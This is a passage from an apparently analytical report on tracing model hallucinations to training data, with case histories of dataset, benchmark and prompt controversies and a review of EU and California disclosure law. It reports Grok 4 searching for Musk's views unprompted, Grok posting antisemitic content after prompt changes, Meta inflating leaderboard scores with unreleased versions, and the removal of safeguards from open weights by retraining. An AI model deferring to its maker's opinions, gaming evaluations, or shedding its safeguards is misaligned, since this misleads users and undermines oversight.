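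A match proves that some words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer. The model might have learned the same claim from thousands of differently worded documents, or produced the sentence without relying on any of them. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence that it is true.

GeekWire reports that Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 to a complex process inside the model, and that Ai2 then found the same sum, with the answer 95, several times in its own training data. Claude's training data may include it too, since many models train on similar text, but Claude could still be calculating the answer. A better test would use sums that never appear in the training data. If the model solved those just as reliably, it wouldn't need to have memorised the others.

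OLMoTrace can also miss the real source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on copied code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on extracts of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on those longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the match.

Some apparent inventions have a source. *HALoGEN* (2025) looked at software packages that eight models had made up, and in one case found about 72% of the names in pretraining data. But OLMo was the only one of the eight with disclosed training data. For the others, a name's presence in a public dataset doesn't show that the model was trained on it.

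Researchers can get closer to a cause by counting how often words occur together. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) did this for an early OLMo model and its roughly 400 million training documents. For each hallucination, the study took the words in the question that triggered it and calculated:

association = documents with both the trigger and the false answer / documents with the trigger

If 1,000 documents contained the trigger and 300 of those also contained the false answer, the association would be 30%. The study compared this figure with how reliably the model repeated the hallucination, and concluded that such associations are effective for tracing hallucinations to the training data. This is better evidence than a single match, but it is still a correlation.

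### Accuracy on rare facts

Kalai and colleagues' theorem links errors to the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. An earlier study by Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to each question and found that models answered more accurately when a question had more relevant documents. *LMEnt* (2025) points out that these counts only approximate how often a fact appears, since a document can be relevant without stating the fact.

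*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared names that appear exactly once in OLMo 2's pretraining data with frequent names. Another model wrote multiple-choice questions from the training passages, and random guessing would get 25% of them right. The table also estimates the share of questions each model answered correctly without guessing, calculated as (accuracy − 25%) / 75%. This assumes that the model guessed at random on all the other questions.

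| OLMo 2 model | Names seen once: correct | Names seen once: estimated known | Frequent names: correct | Frequent names: estimated known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 54% | 38% | 87% | 82% |
| 13 billion | 61% | 48% | 88% | 84% |
| 32 billion | 68% | 58% | 92% | 90% |

The estimates may be too high, because a model can sometimes rule out an implausible option without knowing the answer. Still, the models clearly did worse on rare names.

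This result fits the theory but doesn't test the theorem. The theorem uses facts seen once to estimate how often people will ask about facts the model has never seen. It is compatible with a model learning a fact from one mention, and the OLMo 2 models seem to have learned many that way. Ye and colleagues counted exact spellings of names rather than facts, so a person might appear elsewhere under another spelling. Their questions had no "I don't know" option, so the results don't give a hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience's sense.

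Ye and colleagues also asked each model to judge whether its own answers were right. The largest model judged correctly 92% of the time for frequent names and 67% for names seen once. For events after its training data ended, it judged correctly only about 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A model like this would have trouble judging when to abstain. But the 54% figure comes from questions that all three models had got wrong in all 11 attempts, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this sample is unrepresentative.

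### Changing the data to test the theory

To show that rare facts cause errors, researchers need to change the training data and measure the effect. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) did this with thousands of very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 statements about films, with varying singleton rates (the share of statements that appeared only once). As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

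The 50% result is consistent with the theorem even though the singleton rate was 100%. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and these models became less well calibrated as that rate rose.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two older families of language models, T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, models made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. They also repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, which made the smallest T5 model overconfident about those examples and reduced its hallucination rate by roughly 40%. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chat models, repeating examples at the end increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%.

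This is good evidence that the frequency of facts affects hallucination, but the remedy is less useful than the 40% suggests. The models chose whom to write about, so they could make fewer false statements by writing about people whose biographies had appeared repeatedly in training. That wouldn't help a user who asks about someone else. On direct questions, the T5 model's accuracy stayed roughly level after the change but kept improving without the change.

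Training may go through a dataset several times, so a model can be trained repeatedly on a fact that appears there only once. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) included each fact once and varied the number of passes. Models needed 20 or more passes to minimize errors on these facts, and even then the largest and longest-trained model got about 5% of them wrong. On facts missing from the data, every model had a hallucination rate of at least 50%. The extra passes could also increase errors on these unseen facts.

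Removing rare facts could make models worse at scientific discovery. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then tested them on discoveries made after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models whose training data had more facts that appeared only once consistently made more correct discoveries.

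They explain this with a ratio. If a share γ of the plausible but unconfirmed statements a model generates is true, the model produces γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each falsehood. With γ at 20%, that is one discovery for every four falsehoods. A laboratory that can test each proposal might accept this ratio, but someone asking for a drug dose should not. The result concerns fields with patterns a model can learn, so it doesn't suggest that rare facts would help a model guess birthdays.

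### How facts and false answers emerge together

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed small models throughout their training on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The standard model had 44 million parameters. The researchers tested it on new wordings, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising sentences.

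The model learned in three phases. It first picked up general patterns, such as which universities were common. Its performance then stopped improving for a time almost proportional to the number of people in the data, while it developed the internal connections needed to look up a person by name. In the last phase, it learned facts about individuals. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the second phase, the plateau disappeared.

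The model began to hallucinate in that last phase. Until then, its predictions about people outside the training data reflected how common each attribute was, which is the best anyone could do without other information. Once it started to learn about individuals in the data, it also became overconfident about people who weren't there. It was still less confident about them than about people in the data, so its confidence gave some indication of which answers were unfounded. The biographies included no examples of saying "I don't know", and the experiment can't show how well instruction tuning would have corrected the problem.

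Training the model on data about new people also made it forget much about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original data reduced the damage but didn't prevent the initial drop. Outsiders can do this only if the maker has released that data.

Researchers have also used Olmo's intermediate versions to study how a larger model learns. In an experiment Ai2 describes, they added new facts at early, middle and late stages of pretraining and left the rest of the batch unchanged. The model's confidence in a fact jumped when the fact appeared, faded as training moved on to other text, and jumped again at the next mention. The model learned exact repeats quickly but also forgot them faster, while rewording the fact slowed the forgetting. The timing and wording of mentions therefore matter as well as their number, but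 the singleton rate doesn't measure timing or wording.

### Test questions in the training data

If test questions leak into the training data, memorised answers can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of new questions but 95% of those it saw in training. If a fifth of the benchmark leaked, the model would score 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%.

Makers sometimes disclose that test questions leaked into their training data. The paper *OLMo* (2024) notes that Meta reported test questions from MMLU in the pretraining data for Llama 2. For most models, though, outsiders can only look for indirect signs, such as the suspicious gains from random rewards that Ettinger and colleagues discuss. With open data, anyone can search for the test questions. Ai2 publishes a program for this, and used Olmo 3 to design reinforcement learning experiments in which leaked questions couldn't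 explain the gains.

Ye and colleagues' results show how much seeing the questions during training might help. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems split into a training part and a test part. OLMo 2's training data included the training part but not the test part. The table gives the share of problems each model solved in one attempt, for versions trained by imitation alone and versions also trained with reinforcement learning.

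| OLMo 2 model | Training method | Problems in the training data | Test problems | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | imitation | 21.5% | 17.8% | 3.7 |
| 7 billion | with reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 74.3% | 5.9 |
| 13 billion | imitation | 70.7% | 64.9% | 5.8 |
| 13 billion | with reinforcement learning | 85.7% | 81.0% | 4.7 |
| 32 billion | imitation | 79.9% | 75.6% | 4.3 |
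| 32 billion | with reinforcement learning | 90.1% | 87.6% | 2.5 |

If all the test problems had leaked in the same way, these scores might have been about 2.5 to 6 points too high. This estimate is rough because the two parts may differ slightly in difficulty. Difficulty can easily matter more than having seen the problems, since the 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning solved only 72% of problems from MetaMath, another set in its training data. A leak could also have a larger effect on questions about arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out for itself.

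A search for exact wording would miss reworded test questions. The OLMo 2 models trained with reinforcement learning scored five to eight points lower on GSM1K, a separate set of similar problems, than on GSM8K's test problems. GSM1K may be harder, or OLMo 2's data may contain close variants of the GSM8K test problems. Because the data are public, someone could look for them.

### Smaller models and too much text to read

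The leading models are much larger than the ones researchers can trace, and may behave differently. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. Size clearly affects some of the results above. The gap in accuracy between frequent names and names seen once shrank from 33 points in OLMo 2's smallest version to 24 in its largest. Extending that trend to Kimi K3, which is nearly 90 times larger, would be little more than a guess.

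Other findings should transfer better to closed models. No model, however large, can recall a birthday that isn't in its training data. Researchers can also use an open model to identify a possible cause, then test the prediction on a closed model through its interface. For example, they could ask a commercial model about people who are rarely mentioned in public web data and see whether it abstains less often than it should.

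The amount of data is another obstacle. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 26,000 years without a break to read OLMo 2's training text. Most investigations don't require reading all of it, because a researcher who starts with a particular false answer can search for it. Random samples can answer broader questions. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) used 10% of the documents in OLMo 2's main dataset to estimate how often names appear.

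Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. If 100 of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents contain a false claim, a random sample of a million documents has about a 3% chance of including one of them. A search would find all 100 in seconds, but only if someone already suspected the claim and knew roughly how it was worded.

### Data written by other models

Fully open projects often train on text that another model wrote, such as the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo 3's instruction tuning. A researcher can find an example that contains a false claim. But if the developer of the model that wrote it hasn't disclosed that model's training data, outsiders can't trace the claim further.

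One fault in Apertus 1.5 came from its training data. Some of its training images had machine-written captions that still contained fragments of the instructions given to the captioning model. The pretrained model occasionally repeated those instructions or applied the captions' standard format to unrelated images. Automatic checks had missed the problem, and the team found it by reading the model's output.

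The case also shows why publishing synthetic data helps. The developers could identify the dataset responsible, and anyone else can now filter out the faulty captions without knowing how the captioning model was trained. Developers can make tracing easier by recording which model wrote each example and what instructions it received. They could also use only fully open models to write their data, though the examples might be worse if those models are less capable.

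### Copyright and consent

Copyright law can prevent a developer from republishing text, even where it allows the developer to train on it. Apertus's developers therefore use only data that anyone can download. They exclude paywalled sources and material whose licence forbids commercial use or requires people to share adaptations on the same terms. This makes the data easier to share but leaves out text that could have taught the model more facts.

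Even public data can be hard to reproduce exactly. Some of Apertus's image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the team downloaded the pictures from the original sites. If a site later removes a picture, another researcher may not be able to get it.

Apertus also uses Goldfish loss to prevent the model from memorising text word for word. The training program leaves a random subset of tokens out of the loss, so the model processes them as context but is not trained to predict them. When it starts to reproduce a passage, it will tend to go wrong at those points. This protects authors, but it may make a tool like OLMoTrace less useful, because the model's answers should contain fewer long passages copied from the training data.

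A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could let people search its training data even if it can't publish the data. Liu and colleagues note that any provider with access to a model's full training data could run OLMoTrace, which initially shows only about 80 tokens around a match. Users would have to trust that the index was complete, and the search results might still expose copyrighted or personal text. But a lawyer checking a citation could at least see whether the case name appeared anywhere in the indexed data.

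## Case histories: what happened after weights, data or prompts were released

A lawyer who can search a company's training data may learn where an invented case name came from, but can't make the company correct anything. Forcing a correction takes what Bovens calls a forum, which can demand an explanation and impose consequences. In several cases, something went wrong in public after makers released data, weights or prompts. The release usually helped outsiders find the fault, but whether anyone had to answer for it depended mostly on other things.

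### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of links to about 5.85 billion captioned images on the web. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. He had compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and used this and related methods to identify 3,226 suspected entries. Outside specialists confirmed 1,008 of them.

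That is about one entry in 1.8 million. The real number may well have been higher, because fingerprints match only images the authorities already know about, and many of the linked images were no longer online.

LAION took the dataset down at once. Using lists from child protection organisations, it removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. This is the clearest case here of openness leading to a correction, since Thiel could not have searched a dataset that a company kept on its own servers. But LAION also had a legal reason to act quickly, because possessing or distributing such images is a crime, whereas a researcher who finds ten thousand false birthdays in a dataset has no comparable law to rely on.

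The correction was also incomplete, because people who had downloaded the old list still had it and models already trained on it were unchanged. Publishing the links had itself done some harm, since anyone could use them to find the illegal images.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it said in its announcement, quoted by Willison, that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 there. That score put the model in second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. However, the version tested was optimised for conversation, and Meta released the weights of a different version.

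Users noticed the discrepancy within days. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it ranked below older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality. LMArena's scores work like chess ratings, so a model that leads another by d points is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. A ten-point lead therefore means winning only about 51.4% of the time, and many models are that close together. The votes also measure what people like, so a version tuned to please voters could rise many places without becoming more accurate, and might even become less accurate.

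LMArena did part of what a forum does, but it could not fine Meta or require an explanation. It said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and tightened its rules. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores on certain benchmarks.

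The released weights mattered here because LMArena could be sure it was testing the model that everyone else had. They were much less useful for assessing a second accusation, recounted in *Life After Llama*, that benchmark answers had contaminated Llama 4's training data. Meta denied training on test questions, and outsiders couldn't check the denial by searching the training data because Meta hadn't released it.

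### Grok's published prompts

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the system prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

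Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Because the prompts were now public, outsiders could see that xAI had just added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it deleted the instruction after the posts appeared. Many people therefore concluded that the instruction had caused the posts.

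xAI gave a different explanation on 12 July. It blamed a change to other code, active for about 16 hours, that had fed old instructions to the bot. These told Grok, among other things, to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The published file had apparently not included them. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by removing instructions and rerunning the bot. No outsider could repeat that experiment, so they had to take xAI's word for it.

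The same week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Its prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that, as an xAI product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. Even a complete and accurate prompt may therefore not explain an answer, because much of a model's behaviour comes from training.

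By publishing Grok's prompts, xAI gave outsiders a record of some changes, which is more than most chatbot makers offered. Neither the published prompts nor the promised reviews prevented the second failure. The outside pressure came from governments, which could have acted without the published prompts. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts, and Poland's digital minister said he would report the chatbot to the European Commission.

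### Books3 and the price of saying so

Meta's first LLaMA paper, from February 2023, listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, as one of two sources for the books that made up 4.5% of the training mix. The writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta on 7 July 2023, relying on that passage in their complaint. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

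The dates don't support the conclusion that the lawsuit led Meta to disclose less. The Llama 2 paper came out only eleven days after the complaint, so Meta's researchers must have mostly written it before the suit was filed. They may have feared lawsuits in general, since authors had already sued OpenAI in June. They may also have wanted to keep competitors from learning how the model was trained, which was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4 that March. The order of events is consistent with either motive or both.

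Court filings from the lawsuit, unsealed in early 2025, included an internal Meta email about training on LibGen, a pirate library. The email proposed steps to reduce the company's legal exposure, including not disclosing that use. This is direct evidence that legal risk influenced what Meta planned to say about a later model, though it doesn't establish why the Llama 2 paper was vague.

Here Meta itself revealed the problem, and it did have to answer, because a court can compel a company to hand over its emails. By June 2025, the case had revealed far more about Meta's data than any of Meta's papers had. The judge ruled for Meta that month, finding that these authors had not shown the harm to the market for their books that could have defeated its fair use defence.

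Other developers probably learned that naming a source makes a lawsuit easier to bring. Keeping sources secret does not fully protect a company, since authors sued OpenAI without knowing exactly which books it had used. But a company's lawyers will usually prefer secrecy, and a developer that discloses voluntarily takes on a risk that its less open competitors avoid. Copyright also limits what developers can republish, even when they are willing to do so.

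### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a normal technique when a company owns both models, as when Meta trained a small model from a larger one. American developers object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

On 22 July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Park (2026) reports in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand to get around US export controls. Moonshot had announced K3 six days before Kratsios's statement and was due to release the weights four days after it.

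Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, objected that the few weeks Fable 5 had been public were too little time to collect its answers, train a model on them and release it. This is a strong objection to the claim that Moonshot built all of K3 that way, but a weaker one to the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers in the last stages of training. Instruction tuning, one of those stages, took only about nine days for Olmo 3, although that model is far smaller.

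China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusation that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, which summarises the ministry's statement.

Once the weights were out, anyone could compare K3 with Claude in detail. If the two models shared unusual phrases, refused the same requests and made the same odd mistakes, that would be suggestive, but K3 could have picked up these habits from Claude's answers posted on the web, or from an earlier Claude model. A lack of similarities wouldn't clear Moonshot either, since later training can hide them. The most useful evidence would be Moonshot's training data and Anthropic's records of who had requested unusually large numbers of answers, neither of which is included with open weights.

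Many people therefore made accusations in the dispute, but no neutral body had access to both companies' records. The dispute still affected policy debates. Mozilla writes that Washington considered a ban that summer and decided against it.

### Meta closes its models and partly reopens them

Meta had been the best-known American company to release its models' weights, and many developers had built products on Llama. On 8 April 2026, it launched a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. Kahn pointed out that Muse Spark was even more restricted than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because at first only selected partners could use its programming interface. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The table shows what it did over the next six months.

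| Date (2026) | Model | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Use in Meta's own products, with a private preview for some partners |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | No weights, with no decision on whether to release them |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder | No weights |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Weights, under Meta's own licence |

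Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta launched in August. On 10 August, Meta promised to release its weights "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), and it did so about nine weeks later. By then, Meta had a stronger version, 1.3, which Constantin (2026) covers in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

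The licence also became stricter. Muse Glimmer has a standard open-source licence (Constellation Research, *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*). *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that the new licence requires products to display a label saying that they use the model, and forbids military and critical infrastructure uses. According to Riley, companies that sell the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement once their gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months, but Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gives the threshold as $20 million a month.

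Lambert also warns that the conditions cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use its answers to train other models. That could matter to fully open projects, which often rely on text from other models. But he expects many people to ignore the licence and expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it. This is sensible, but it means that outsiders who use the weights as a check on Meta are again testing a different model from the one in its products. The difference may be small, since Lambert puts it at about one point on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. But a change that barely affects a general index could still greatly change how often the model declines to answer.

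Meta could not take back the Llama weights it had already released, but it stopped releasing new ones, and developers who depended on new releases had no say. Its change of course in August shows that commercial pressure can also push a company towards openness. Constellation Research attributes the change to customers' rising costs and their wish to control their own models. In both cases, Meta decided which model to release, when, and on what terms. A hospital or regulator that depends on voluntary releases has to plan for them to stop.

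### Seeing without being able to act

Long before these cases, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticised the faith in disclosure in their 2018 article *Seeing without knowing*, which lists ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. They argue that people may learn about a fault without having the power to get it fixed, and may see a system without understanding it. They also warn that disclosure can cause harm, and that a snapshot may miss how a system changes over time.

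Grok illustrates several of these at once. The public could read its prompt, but the published file covered only part of the service, and nobody outside xAI could test which instruction had caused the antisemitic posts. LAION's links show that disclosure can do harm. Ananny and Crawford want people to look at the whole arrangement around an algorithm, including who made it, who profits and who can intervene, rather than conclude that secrecy is better.

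David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make a more economic argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). They accept that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argue that it does little to spread power, because a few companies still control the computing resources, the data and the standard development tools, and can pay for the labour. Large companies can also benefit from other people's free work on their open models and use the word "open" to argue for lighter regulation.

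Muse Spark Open fits this description fairly well. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that people can run it at home, which takes two top-end Apple desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them. It recommends adapting the model with PyTorch, a toolkit that began at Meta, but nobody can train a comparable model from scratch on such machines. Even OpenUK, which campaigns for openness, similarly observes that a single company usually trains a model and releases it finished, whereas communities of volunteers and firms built much open-source software together.

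Advocates reasonably reply that partial independence is still worth having. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. It does so under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Access to a rented model would not have given the broadcaster that control.

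Supporters of openness can also point to competition. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' index and cost 60% as much. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, measured by tokens. These figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly, so they are weak evidence about the whole market. But they show that customers who can choose between models often choose open ones, and being able to switch gives customers some power over sellers. Chinese companies built seven of those eight models, however, so the choice is still among a small number of large developers.

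In an interview covered by The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, Mark Zuckerberg said he was much more worried about a small number of labs or people controlling such capable AI. Meta weakened his argument by keeping the weights of its best model to itself. But the concern applies regardless of Meta's conduct, because outsiders would find it harder to check companies' claims if only a few companies had capable models.

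### Weights that nobody can recall

The main drawback of releasing weights is that it is permanent. Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights in early March 2023, and they spread widely despite Meta's attempts to have copies removed. A maker can withdraw a hosted model or fix it for everybody, but once weights are released, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

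Its safeguards can also be removed, because the seller's filters don't come with the weights and people can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded in April that the remaining risks were acceptable "for release in Meta AI", where the company controlled the surrounding service. That judgement didn't automatically apply to a model that anyone can download and alter, so Meta added more safety training in October.

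Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the right question is how much risk a release adds:

marginal risk = risk with the released weights − risk from what people can already use

People can already use search engines, closed models and earlier open models. If a model gives instructions that are on the first page of a web search, releasing it adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues also want an assessment to consider existing defences, such as spam filters against fraudulent emails, and how easily society could strengthen them. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found that most of it had not assessed added risk in this way. The evidence of added harm was stronger for sexual images made without consent.

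Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3. It was slightly ahead of other open-weight models on some biology tests, but not by enough to change much. This is useful evidence because the researchers tested the model with its safeguards removed. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and a later attacker might find a better method.

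Another 2025 study, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, suggests that a model never trained on a dangerous subject is harder to misuse than one trained to refuse questions about it. The researchers filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. The resulting models lost little general ability and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, but they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt.

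By October 2026, people could already download Kimi K3, which scored 85 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 76.4 for Muse Spark Open, in Meta's own tests, reported by Riley. In at least this respect, the comparison favoured releasing Muse Spark Open, because someone looking for an unguarded coding model would have gained little from it. The release may have added more in the use of software tools, since Muse Spark Open beat every rival Meta listed on MCP-Atlas, which tests that skill. Neither benchmark measures harm directly.

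This reasoning is weaker when many companies use it in turn. If ten releases each raise a risk by 5% over the one before, every company can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have raised the risk by 63%. The comparison with closed models can also mislead, because their operators can monitor use and intervene. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X after Grok made sexualised images of real people. The harm came from a hosted service, so X could restrict the feature for everyone using it there.

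Meta published some safety results with Muse Spark Open on 15 October, but said the full evaluation report would follow. If the report or an outside test reveals a serious fault, Meta can stop distributing the weights and warn the people who already have them, but it can't make those people stop using the model.

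## Legal disclosure duties and private access for auditors

Meta decided for itself when to publish the full safety evaluation of Muse Spark Open, but the European Union and California require developers to publish some information about their training data. Some developers have also begun to let chosen evaluators read confidential files and report on them.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind all the well-known chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, developers who put such a model on the EU market have had four duties:

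- write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content they used for training

Only the summary has to be public. The technical documentation should be much more informative, because it covers the training methods, the origin of the data and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, like the one OpenAI added to GPT-4o, would probably belong there.

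The European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules in the first year, but its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the office can now request documents, access models for testing, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

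The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus, which the Council adopted on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Cooley confirms that the duties for general-purpose models and the enforcement date stayed the same. The amendments gave the AI Office sole supervision of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The office's supervision should therefore cover ChatGPT as well as the GPT models behind it.

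But the Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, such as those that grade exams or screen job applicants. These rules, which require an appropriate level of accuracy, are the part of the Act that deals most directly with wrong answers.

### What a training summary leaves out

The Commission published a template for the training summary in July 2025. In it, developers describe the types of data, the main sources, and how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. Many of their answers can be very broad. For text, one size band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as a dataset a thousandth that size.

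Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that kind they used. Meta's first LLaMA paper listed two book sources, including Books3, that together made up 85 gigabytes of about 4.7 terabytes, or 1.8%. This rule would therefore probably not have required Meta to name Books3, although naming it gave authors grounds to sue.

Under the template, developers list the top 10% of domain names they crawled themselves, ranked by amount of content, and small companies give a shorter list. A large newspaper could probably find out whether its site is on the list. If the site of a small clinic that publishes drug guidelines is not listed, the clinic could not tell whether the developer skipped it or took less content from it than from other sites.

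### What open-source developers are excused from

The Act exempts developers of some open-source models from the first two duties, which are to provide technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on the model. These developers still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people freely use, modify and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

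The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would probably fail this test, because both require some companies to sign a separate agreement. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence should pass.

Developers lose the exemption if their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter per training token. For the largest Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, that gives about 10²⁴, a tenth of the threshold. The original 70-billion-parameter Apertus, with 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 6 × 10²⁴, also below the threshold.

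Exempting Olmo 3 from documentation duties deprives the public of little information, since anyone can read its training recipe. But a company can get the same exemption by publishing only weights and basic information under a permissive licence, without releasing its data or training code. The AI Office then doesn't receive the document with the most information about how the model was trained. The exemption also gives companies a reason for open-washing.

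### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of them, including the data's sources, when the developer collected the data, and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general ban on unfair business practices.

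The table shows how well the two laws' minimum requirements would answer some concrete questions.

| Question | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use a particular public dataset? | Yes, if the dataset is large enough | Only if the developer names its sources instead of describing them |
| Did it crawl a particular website? | Yes, if the site is among the largest sources | Probably not |
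| Did it buy or license any data? | Yes, but not from whom | Yes, but not necessarily from whom |
| Did it use synthetic data? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the data contain a particular false claim? | No | No |
| Did training reward "I don't know" more than a wrong guess? | No | No |

An author would also learn little from a developer's answer to California's question about copyright. Almost any large collection of web pages contains copyrighted text, so a truthful "yes" doesn't reveal whether the author's own book is in the training data.

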